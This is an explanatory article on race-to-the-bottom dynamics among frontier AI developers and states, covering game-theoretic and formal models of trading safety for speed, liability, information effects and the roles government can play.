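# Race-to-the-bottom dynamics in AI safety and whether government involvement can worsen them

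## What a race to the bottom in AI safety means

In a race to the bottom, competitors each lower a standard because their rivals may do so, and all end up with a lower standard than they would jointly choose. In artificial intelligence (AI), the competitors are mainly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The standard is the care they take with a new system: how long they test it, how well they secure it against misuse, and whether they hold it back if the tests go badly. The worry is that each developer will take less care than it would like because it fears a less careful rival will get ahead.

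Governments can reduce or intensify a race to the bottom. A minimum safety standard that binds every developer in a country removes their reason to undercut one another. But a government that wants its developers to beat another country's may hurry them along. Both possibilities were under discussion in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the leaders of other American AI firms soon supported him and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms.

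### From company charters to AI

The idea comes from American corporate law. A company in the United States may take its charter from one state and do business in another, and the chartering state collects fees and taxes. In his dissent in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), a Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores, Justice Louis Brandeis described how states had competed for this income by loosening their corporation laws. New York lost incorporations to New Jersey, which had a laxer law, and relaxed its own in 1890. Two years later, its governor approved a special charter for General Electric that copied the New Jersey act, on the ground that the company would otherwise go to New Jersey. New York revised its law again later that year and in 1901, but the seven largest trusts of 1904 still all held New Jersey charters. Writers often credit Brandeis with the phrase "race to the bottom",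 but his actual words, in FindLaw's text of the case, were "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity."

In a 1974 *Yale Law Journal* article, the legal scholar William Cary brought the same charge against Delaware, which had by then taken New Jersey's place, and called for national standards. Scholars still disagree about whether Delaware's success made corporate law worse or better. Roe (2003) argues in *Delaware's Competition* that this debate is misconceived, because the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government, which takes over the big issues or threatens to. Countries that compete over AI have no such authority above them.

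Brandeis and Cary wrote about regulatory competition, in which governments adjust their rules to attract or keep firms, or to keep pace with other countries. Writers on AI use "race to the bottom" for competition in which developers cut their own spending on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, traces this idea to a 2016 mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

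People often treat these two races as one, though either can happen without the other. A developer may skimp on testing even if its country's law never changes, and a legislature may weaken a law that developers obeyed easily. Each race can also worsen the other. AI companies can relocate fairly easily, as Askell and colleagues point out, so a national rule that stops developers from undercutting one another on safety may lead countries to compete for those developers by weakening their rules.

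### The argument about developers

The case for expecting a race to the bottom among developers rests on four premises:

1. Safety costs a developer speed or resources.
2. Being first pays.
3. Much of the harm from an unsafe system falls on people other than its developer.
4. No binding agreement holds rivals back.

Suppose that all four are true and one company moves money from safety testing to faster development. Its expected place in the race improves and its competitors' places get worse, so they have a reason to do the same. Askell and colleagues observe that once every company has done this, they are in much the same order as before but with riskier systems. In the extreme case, even the winner is barely better off for having competed.

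A developer's safety tax is the time, money and performance it gives up to make a system safer. The tax includes testing and research. It also includes lower performance, as when the maker of a self-driving car limits the car's speed, and lost income, as when a company refuses to build a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, is also faster and easier to build without regard for safety. The argument applies only to safety work that brings no commercial return, because developers already have a business reason to do the rest. For example, customers want a model that reliably follows instructions.

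Another reason to doubt that haste reduces safety is that alignment research, which aims to make systems act as their users or designers intend, may depend on more capable models, both to study and to use as research assistants. Slowing the development of models would then slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present this as one of the better arguments for racing, although they reject its conclusion.

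A first-mover advantage is the extra gain from developing or releasing a system before rivals do. The leader can patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. But latecomers can copy the leader's research at little expense, learn from its mistakes in the market, and enter when the law is clearer. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these benefits often outweigh those of going first, and they present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic case. A race also doesn't need an endpoint, since staying ahead may be enough of a reward. In that case, the size of the lead over the next developer matters most, and a leader far in front has less reason to trade safety for speed.

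An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. The brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall over 8,000 vehicles in 2018 threatened pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who had bought the cars. The premise that others bear some of the harm would fail if courts, regulators and insurers could make a developer pay for all the damage it does. They can make it pay for some, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one a hundred times worse.

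Firms might race even if they had to pay for all the harm they caused, so the premise that outsiders bear some of the harm is less essential than it looks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only loss from a disaster is the two firms' own future profits. At intermediate levels of risk, both firms may still race, although both would do better by holding back. Harm to outsiders strengthens the temptation to race and gives the public a stake in the outcome.

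The remaining condition for a race to the bottom is that the firms have no binding agreement. A law or an enforceable contract would provide one. Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. Askell and colleagues report that the American nuclear operators' inspection body has generally done better than the chemical industry's programme, perhaps because a government regulator backs the nuclear body with real sanctions. Firms might also hold back without any agreement if each knows that the other would respond to a burst of speed by speeding up too. This requires each firm to see what the other is doing, because a developer that can keep a new model inside the company for months can build up a lead before anyone responds.

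### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Two games from game theory capture different versions of the problem. In each, developers A and B choose between caution and racing without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's; only the order of the numbers matters. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is cautious | B races |
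|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to show how advocates of a race to AGI see the world, and go on to dispute them. If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by being cautious. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both being cautious.

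Lowering the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 2 turns the game into a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag.

| Stag hunt | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now each developer does best by matching the other's choice. The game has two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Whether both developers end up cautious or both race depends on what they expect of each other. Let p be the probability A assigns to B being cautious. Caution is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2, so A should be cautious if p is above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p, which exceeds 3p for every possible p, so A would race even if it were certain that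 B would be cautious.

In a stag hunt, trust alone can sustain caution. Inspections or shared test results may be enough, without fines, if they convince each developer that the other is holding back. But two developers who would both prefer caution will still race if each is sufficiently afraid that the other will. A prisoner's dilemma needs a remedy that changes the payoffs, such as fines.

Much of the disagreement over AI races is about how bad it is to win one recklessly. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race between states to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a stag hunt (or "trust dilemma"). It argues that such a race is so dangerous that a state confident of its rival's restraint would hold back too. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or the prize enormous, would expect that state to race anyway. The payoffs may not form a dilemma at first. In the game that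 *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes, two reckless players do better in each round than two safe ones, and only the risk that builds up over the whole race can reverse this. Repeated play can also encourage restraint, because a player who expects to meet the same rival again has a reputation to protect and retaliation to fear.

### What makes cooperation more likely

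Askell and colleagues derive five factors from a general version of these tables. Each corresponds to p or to a payoff in the prisoner's dilemma above.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer expects the other to be cautious | p rises |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are cautious | 3 rises |
| Low exposure | A developer loses little if it alone is cautious | 0 rises |
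| Low advantage | A developer gains little by racing against a cautious rival | 4 falls |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both race | 2 falls |

The factors affect one another. Evidence that a rival has little to gain from racing is also a reason to trust that rival, and each side tends to return the other's trust or suspicion. Cooperation is harder when the contest is close, because a small burst of speed can change who wins. Liability for accidents helps by making racing less profitable, whether or not the rival races. With the numbers above, trust doesn't help until one of the payoffs changes.

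As Askell and colleagues acknowledge, real companies repeatedly decide how much to spend on safety, rather than choosing once between two options. They may also neglect safety without meaning to, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has kept its word. An agreement "to develop responsibly" is hard to enforce if nobody can say what counts as a breach.

### How competition can raise safety

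Competition can also produce a race to the top, in which parties raise a standard because customers, staff, investors or regulators reward it. If buyers can tell which product is safer, they will pay more for it, and the maker of a dangerous one loses sales and reputation and may face legal action. Employees matter too, since many care how their work affects other people.

Drug companies profit from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure together make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures, which has raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept. These pressures look weaker in AI. Few customers can judge the safety of a large neural network, and waiting for accidents to reveal it is a poor method if the first serious accident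 may be irreversible. Customers also pay mainly for safety in their own use. For example, a bank will pay more for a model that makes fewer errors with its accounts than for one that is harder for a stranger to turn into a weapon.

The public sometimes gains when companies fail to cooperate. In a price war, every seller would prefer higher prices, but buyers benefit because the sellers cannot agree to charge them. Competition law protects that kind of rivalry. Competition that leads companies to cut safety is different when the risk falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

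### The argument about government

The hope that government will stop the race and the fear that it will worsen it share a starting point. The fear needs three further premises:

1. A government can change what developers gain from speed and from caution more than anyone else can.
2. Governments are themselves rivals, and regard advanced AI as a source of military and economic power.
3. No government can bind the developers of a rival country.
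4. A government afraid of falling behind will prefer measures that speed up its own developers to measures that slow them down.

If only the premise about government power is true, the state is the obvious body to impose the binding rule that developers lack. If the others are also true, the state may use the same power to increase the reward for winning and the penalty for holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the outlook that would lead it to do so, in which a state should avoid anything that slows its own frontier development and try to slow its competitors'. As examples of official support for racing, they cite a US congressional commission, which in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the American AI Action Plan of 2025, whose title includes "Winning the Race". According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, officials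 in such a contest might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

Each premise could fail. Developers may move abroad or advance faster than regulators can keep up. Officials may decide that AGI would not bring lasting dominance, or that losing control of it threatens every country alike. A treaty with inspections could bind a rival's developers through the rival's government. A government may also decide that domestic accidents would harm it more than a few months' delay. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that heavy state involvement can make a race more competitive, but also that races can arise purely between companies when states give them wide autonomy.

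"Government involvement" covers at least six roles, and each can work in either direction:

- As a regulator, a government can set a minimum that no developer may undercut, or weaken its rules to keep up with other countries.
- As a buyer, it can refuse systems that fail safety tests, or reward whoever delivers first with the fewest restrictions.
- As a funder, it can pay for safety research that companies neglect, or subsidise the race for more capable models.
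- As a builder, it can replace competing private developers with a centralised project, one effort under government leadership or control, which may end the race at home and intensify the one abroad.
- As a controller of inputs such as advanced chips, it can favour careful developers with early access, or cut off a rival country and so give it a reason to race harder.
- As an enforcer of competition law, it can allow developers to share safety research and agree on safety standards, or deter them by treating such cooperation as collusion.

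## Mathematical models of developers trading safety for speed

The two-by-two games leave out how much care a developer chooses to take, which depends on how strong it believes itself and its rivals to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of that choice. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute released the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Researchers who later modeled AI races often built on this model or disputed it.

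### The Armstrong model

In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' AIs never run, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

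A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and the rival's system works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad a rival's success is for the team. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The upper limit μ shows how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so if μ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest, fully cautious one by doing so. If μ is 5, skipping precautions seldom changes the teams' ranking.

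The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium in the teams' safety levels. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach it by each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others' reductions, until no team gains by going further. How far they reduce precautions depends on what the teams know.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its own victory is worth s to it and a rival's is worth s(1 − e), so replacing a rival's victory with its own is worth the difference, se. The gain from the cut is εse/μ. The cost comes from the races it would have won anyway, which now carry an extra risk ε of disaster, so the cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal:

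se/μ = 1/n, and so s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams rises, because a team that will probably lose suffers little from its own recklessness.

Now let each team know its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. The balance of gain and cost is the same as before, with one complication. Stronger rivals also take more precautions, which bunches the scores together, so a small cut in safety overtakes more of them. Writing s′ for the rate at which safety rises with capability, the balance simplifies to se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′). A straight line solves it:

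s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1

Strong teams can afford precautions and weak ones gamble. With two teams and e = 1, each sets its safety at half its capability.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second best matters. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the runner-up to overtake. To draw level with a leader at safety s, the runner-up must lower its own safety to s − Δ. Winning on those terms is worth s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up stops competing when these are equal:

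s − Δ = (1 − e)s, and so s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

At e = 1, a leader who is 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk of disaster, and a leader who is 1 ahead runs none.

Averaging the winner's risk over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall probability of disaster. At μ = 1, the formulas give these figures:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
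| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The first row is easy to check. With two teams, the winner's capability averages two thirds. Under private information, the winner sets its safety at half its capability, so its safety averages one third. Under public information, the leader's average safety is the average gap between the two teams, which is also one third, so the risk is two thirds in both cases.

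These percentages are not forecasts. They are high partly because μ = 1 makes corner-cutting so effective. Doubling μ to 2 lowers those in the first row to 0%, 33% and 42%. The 0% in the last row becomes 17% if e rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The direction of each effect is more useful than the exact percentages. In the model, risk never rises when enmity falls or when skill matters more.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it under private information. At e = 0.5 and μ = 3, the risk is 8% with two teams and 17% with five. At μ = 4, it is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. When teams know nothing about each other, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely beats four rivals.

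### Does information make a race more dangerous?

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger surprisingly grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. They called this an information hazard, a case in which true information does harm.

Part of the claim holds throughout their model. Teams are never less safe when none of them knows its own or its rivals' capabilities than when they have some of that information. A team without it might be the strongest, and cutting corners would then endanger a win it would have had anyway. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a clearer reason to cut corners.

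The claim that public information is worse than private information is less robust. It holds at full enmity when μ is above 1, as in the 33% and 42% above. It fails at e = 0.5 and μ = 1, where the risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public. A leader takes every precaution when it can see that it is more than 0.5 ahead, which happens a quarter of the time. A team that knows only its own capability would need a capability of 1.5 to take every precaution, and the maximum is 1. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in their discussion but not in their abstract.

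Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, trace the stronger claim to another assumption. In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is minute. Real research involves luck, so they give two competing states a probability of winning that depends on their scores, k₁ and k₂:

probability that state 1 wins = exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

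The number m is decisiveness, or how strongly a difference in score determines who wins. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the 2013 model, in which the state with the higher score always wins.

Public information now makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart and more fiercely if they discover they are close. The fiercer competition between close states depends on decisiveness, because giving up safety for a tiny lead makes little sense if that lead hardly changes the odds of winning. At μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below it. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly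 to a fall in decisiveness because they can't tell whether the race is close.

Decisiveness is also only part of the explanation, because public information does clear harm only if skill varies enough between competitors as well. With the same μ and e, the 2013 formulas, where decisiveness is infinite, give 49% for both private and public information.

Under the corrected result, disclosing capabilities can help or hurt, depending on how predictable progress is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers must search through many ideas. If scaling up known kinds of models is enough to reach AGI, the race is probably more decisive, which makes disclosing capabilities more dangerous. If AGI needs an unforeseen discovery, disclosing them is probably safer than hiding them.

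Complete ignorance is still the safest condition in the revised model, but nobody can choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this condition, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers have since watched each other's models improve for years and know much more.

In both models, competitors also choose only once and never react to each other. Learning about a rival can then lead a team to gamble, but no team can use what it learns to enforce restraint. In the continuous game that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, each firm watches the other and can change speed at any moment, so secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. This result is compatible with the information hazard, because seeing a close rival makes a team more reckless when it decides only once, but a long race is easier to slow when firms can see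 and respond to each other's moves.

### When to release a system

In the models so far, a developer decides how safe to make its system. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model the more visible decision of when to release it. Their game has two firms and two periods. Each firm's system is unsafe with probability λ, and neither firm initially knows whether its own is. A firm can release its system immediately and find out, or test it privately for one period and then decide whether to release it. The test never flags a safe system, but it catches an unsafe one only some of the time. If a system is 60% likely to be unsafe and the test catches half of all unsafe systems, a clean result lowers that probability to 43%.

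A firm that has the market to itself earns a profit of 1 per period from a safe system. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe as soon as the firm releases it, and the firm pays a liability L and withdraws it. The two firms' risks are correlated, because modern AI systems rest on a few similar foundations and may share the same flaws. A firm that releases a safe system alone in the first period has a first-mover advantage and keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives in the second.

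The simplest case has a perfect test and an early release that loses money on average. Early release then teaches the firms nothing that the test wouldn't, so together they do best by waiting. Let E be the expected loss from going early alone. Let G be the reward for getting in first, which is the probability that both systems are safe multiplied by the extra market share, over one half, that the first mover keeps. (This counts profits in the two periods equally.) If both firms go early, they share the market and each bears only half the loss. Three outcomes are possible:

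- If G is greater than E, each firm releases early whatever the other does. Both would earn more by waiting, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If G lies between E/2 and E, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. The game is a stag hunt, and Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome a race driven by fear of missing out.
- If G is less than E/2, both wait.

For example, let λ be 55% and L be 1. The expected loss E is then 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two risks, both systems are safe with probability 33%. If the first mover keeps 90% of the market, G is 0.13 and both firms race. If it keeps 70%, G is 0.065 and they race only out of fear of missing out. At 60%, G is 0.03 and neither races. Correlation makes the race worse because an early start is an advantage when both systems are safe, and when two firms build on similar technology, a firm whose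 system is safe will probably face a safe competitor later. If the two risks were independent, both systems would be safe only 20% of the time, and even a 90% share would leave G at 0.08, too low for racing to be the best choice against a rival that waits.

With an imperfect test, waiting has another attraction, because a firm can watch what happens to its rival. Choi and colleagues find three regimes when L is 1, the two periods count equally and λ is above one half:

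| Regime | Where it arises | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Lower risk and a strong first-mover advantage; at λ = 60%, the first mover keeps more than 75% of the market | Both firms release early, although they would earn more by both waiting |
| Insufficient entry | A weaker first-mover advantage, or λ between 67% and 73% whatever the advantage | One or both firms hold back, although they would earn more by both releasing early |
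| No distortion | λ above about 73% | Neither firm releases early, and this is also best for the two together |

The table shows which problem can occur in each regime. Whether it does occur depends on the quality of the test and the correlation of the risks. The table also assumes that firms settle on the better outcome whenever two are possible. Without that assumption, races driven by fear of missing out appear across a much wider range, including parts of the regime of insufficient entry. Better testing does not always prevent races. It makes waiting more attractive, but it also widens the set of cases in which waiting would be best for the two firms together, and in some of these cases the firms race instead.

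"Insufficient" here refers to the firms' profits. If a catastrophe would greatly harm society, the public is usually better off when neither firm releases early, so it might welcome their hesitation.

Choi and colleagues also work out how much of the harm a developer should pay for. Take a single firm with no competitors, and let D be the total harm to society if the system is unsafe. If it is safe, the firm gains 1 and consumers gain C. An immediate release pays for the firm if (1 − λ) − λL is positive. It benefits society if (1 − λ)(1 + C) − λD is positive. Dividing the second expression by 1 + C turns it into the first, provided that

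L = D/(1 + C)

With that liability, the firm makes the choice society would want, both on whether to release its system and on whether to test it first. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, the firm should be liable for half the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would make it too cautious, because it would bear the full cost of a failure but receive only part of the benefit of a success.

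The formula has two weaknesses as a remedy for races. It aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm may still rush to get ahead of the other. And for a large enough disaster, D/(1 + C) exceeds everything the developer owns. In the model, a firm can also end the harm by withdrawing an unsafe system after one period, which fits a faulty product much better than a system that escapes its developer's control.

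### How well the assumptions hold

Armstrong and colleagues treat safety and speed as strict substitutes. Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by exactly one unit, whether the team is strong or weak and whether the precaution is its first or its last. Real precautions vary far more, and some barely slow development or save as much time as they take. If those precautions removed most of the danger, competition would threaten only the rest, and the model's estimate of the risk would be too high.

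Fudenberg and Koh drop the substitution. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays below the level that safety research has reached, and the danger grows as that firm moves further above it. A firm can reduce the danger only by slowing down. Suppose two equally advanced firms could increase their profits by 20% a year at full speed, and safety research moves at half that speed. Keeping to its pace would lower their profit growth by 10 percentage points. If exceeding the safety level brings a constant risk of disaster above about 10% a year, the two firms earn more by keeping to the pace of safety research than by racing.

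Firms may race even when the risk is high, and racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is higher still. Faster safety research favours restraint, but even safety research that advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI doesn't rule out a race, since each firm may still expect the other to race.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can make a risky technology safer by waiting before they use it. If the states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use the technology in its risky form unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wide gap in this model is more dangerous than a narrow one when enmity is high, and less dangerous when enmity is low. In the 2013 model with public information, a wide gap is always safer. That result therefore depends on the laggard having no dangerous option left.

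The second assumption is that there is one prize and only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the part about disaster by letting the loser's precautions count as well. In the two-team case with no information, μ = 1, e = 1 and certain victory for the best score, safety falls from 50% when only the winner's precautions matter to 25% when both teams' matter equally, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Each team now gets only half the benefit of its own precautions and relies on the other team for the rest. This version seems closer to present conditions, in which several developers run powerful systems at the same time.

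The prize may also be smaller or less secure than in the models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a rival can steal a leader's model, or enough of its research to erase much of its lead, and can try to sabotage the leader's work. They conclude that the expected benefit of racing against a country that holds back is modestly lower than advocates of racing assume. In Choi and colleagues' model, the first mover wins only a larger share of the market, and whether developers race at all depends on the size of that share.

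The results of these models depend on who suffers from a disaster as well as who wins the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, everyone shares the loss. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which developers who ignore safety advance faster but risk a setback that wipes out only their own gains, as when a faulty product ruins the company that made it. A developer that ignores safety half the time runs half the risk of one that always ignores it. Careful developers get less reward for their care if a catastrophe would destroy them too.

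Finally, the competitors in these models start with the same view of the risks. Armstrong's teams know that if they choose a safety level of 0.6, the risk of disaster is 40%. They also agree about how bad a disaster would be. Choi and colleagues allow uncertainty about whether a system is safe, but both firms start from the same estimate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that even people who are trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. This matters in a race because the developer with the most optimistic estimate may set the pace for the others.

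### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Advocates of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a formal version for competing economies. In its model, each economy's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If work on alignment slows the growth of capability, an economy that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, so both end up with less safety than would be best for the world. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the measure of security contains no term for a disaster. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. Anyone who thinks governments or companies also weigh the danger of misalignment has a reason to reject the model.

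Putting the disaster back can change the game. A version of this argument that circulated in August 2026 needs four quantities. Let W be the value of winning with a system that stays under control, Y the loss if the rival does so, X the loss from a disaster, and q the probability that whoever builds the system loses control of it. If both sides build, each has an even chance of being first. Side A's payoffs are:

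| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0 | −(1 − q)Y − qX |
| **A builds** | (1 − q)W − qX | ½(1 − q)(W − Y) − qX |

Building against a rival that has paused is worth less than pausing too if (1 − q)W − qX is below zero, and this happens when

q > W/(W + X)

Above that threshold, the race is a stag hunt. The threshold for q is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. When q is close to zero, the race may not be a dilemma at all, because both sides would rather build than pause if the gain from winning is greater than the harm from losing.

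The loss from a rival's victory, Y, doesn't appear in the threshold, so fear of losing cannot turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But a larger Y means that each side needs more trust in the other before it pauses. Let W and Y be 1, X be 9 and q be 20%. Side A should then pause if it thinks that B will pause with a probability of at least 44%. If Y is 5 instead, the required probability is 71%. A country that greatly fears defeat can therefore prefer a mutual pause but not trust its rival enough to begin one.

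Disagreement about q is another obstacle. With X at nine times W, a government that puts the risk at 5% will build even if it is sure its rival would pause. A rival that puts the risk at 20% would like to pause, but not alone, so both will build unless the first government changes its mind.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend the argument to two states of unequal strength. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. A pause costs a state some capability without removing it from the contest, so a strong leader can pause and still win. Depending on the gap between the states and the cost of losing control, they may be in any of four situations:

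- In harmony, the cost of a catastrophe is so high that both pause.
- In trust, they are in a stag hunt.
- In preemption, both race. This includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- In subversion, the leader pauses, and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level, because a small advantage in speed can then decide the race. A smaller reward for winning makes a pause easier to sustain. Some uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither state can then be confident that a sprint would succeed. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the risk they perceive, so a government that dismisses the risk will race even if a pause would serve it better.

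Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence. However, they write that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium, and they base their optimism on a growing perception of the danger.

Tan (2025) gives the best reply in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that a shared disaster stops deterring anyone once a race is under way. Tan's model is more elaborate, with competitors choosing when to deploy AGI as its value changes over time, but the table above shows the main step. In the column where B builds, the term −qX appears in both of A's payoffs, because A suffers from B's disaster as much as from its own. The term cancels out when A compares the two payoffs. Only the chance of winning remains, so A builds no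 matter how large X is.

Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which each competitor deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse potential disaster enlarges this region, because it raises how valuable AGI must be to justify the risk of deploying it but doesn't delay deployment driven by fear of a rival. Tan therefore expects smaller accidents to fail as warnings, since the winner would still take everything.

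In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the first-mover advantage. Tan doesn't dispute this for competitors who have yet to start. They could still end up in either column, and the payoff for a mutual pause doesn't include −qX. Tan's competitors are already in the second column and take the rival's acceleration as given. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a rival could still decide to stop, and whether anyone would believe that it had.

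The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whether or not A continues, which is not the case in Armstrong's model. With two teams and public information, the leader takes risks because the other team is close, so if the runner-up visibly withdrew, the leader could take every precaution. A's restraint would then reduce q, and the disaster would count in A's decision again. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a sufficiently fearful state pauses even while its rival races, because pausing ensures that if it does win, its victory is safe.

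Fudenberg and Koh's model and Tan's model both include a disaster that would harm every competitor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk rules out permanent racing, because firms can slow down at any time and each knows that the other also wants to survive. In Tan's model, competitors make one irreversible decision to deploy, and the loser gets almost nothing. If AI advances through many visible steps, a developer can slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it does not. The developer would have no time to do this if the decisive advance came in a single step taken in secret.

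## Mathematical models of what government intervention does to the race

In the models discussed so far, developers or states compete with no authority above them. A government can change such a race from outside, by merging competitors, rationing their computing power, punishing carelessness or paying for safety research, or it can enter the race itself. Economists and political scientists have modelled all of these interventions and found that nearly every one can help or do harm, depending on the conditions.

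### Merging firms and rationing computing power

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe but delays the AGI's arrival. Firms compete with resources that a government can ration or hand out, such as computing power, whereas in Armstrong's model a team's capability is a matter of luck.

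The model's main result about market structure is that fragmentation, the division of the same total resources among more firms, shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI, allowing for the risk of catastrophe, turns from positive to negative. Firms race anyway. Dziuda gave a reason similar to Tan's to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

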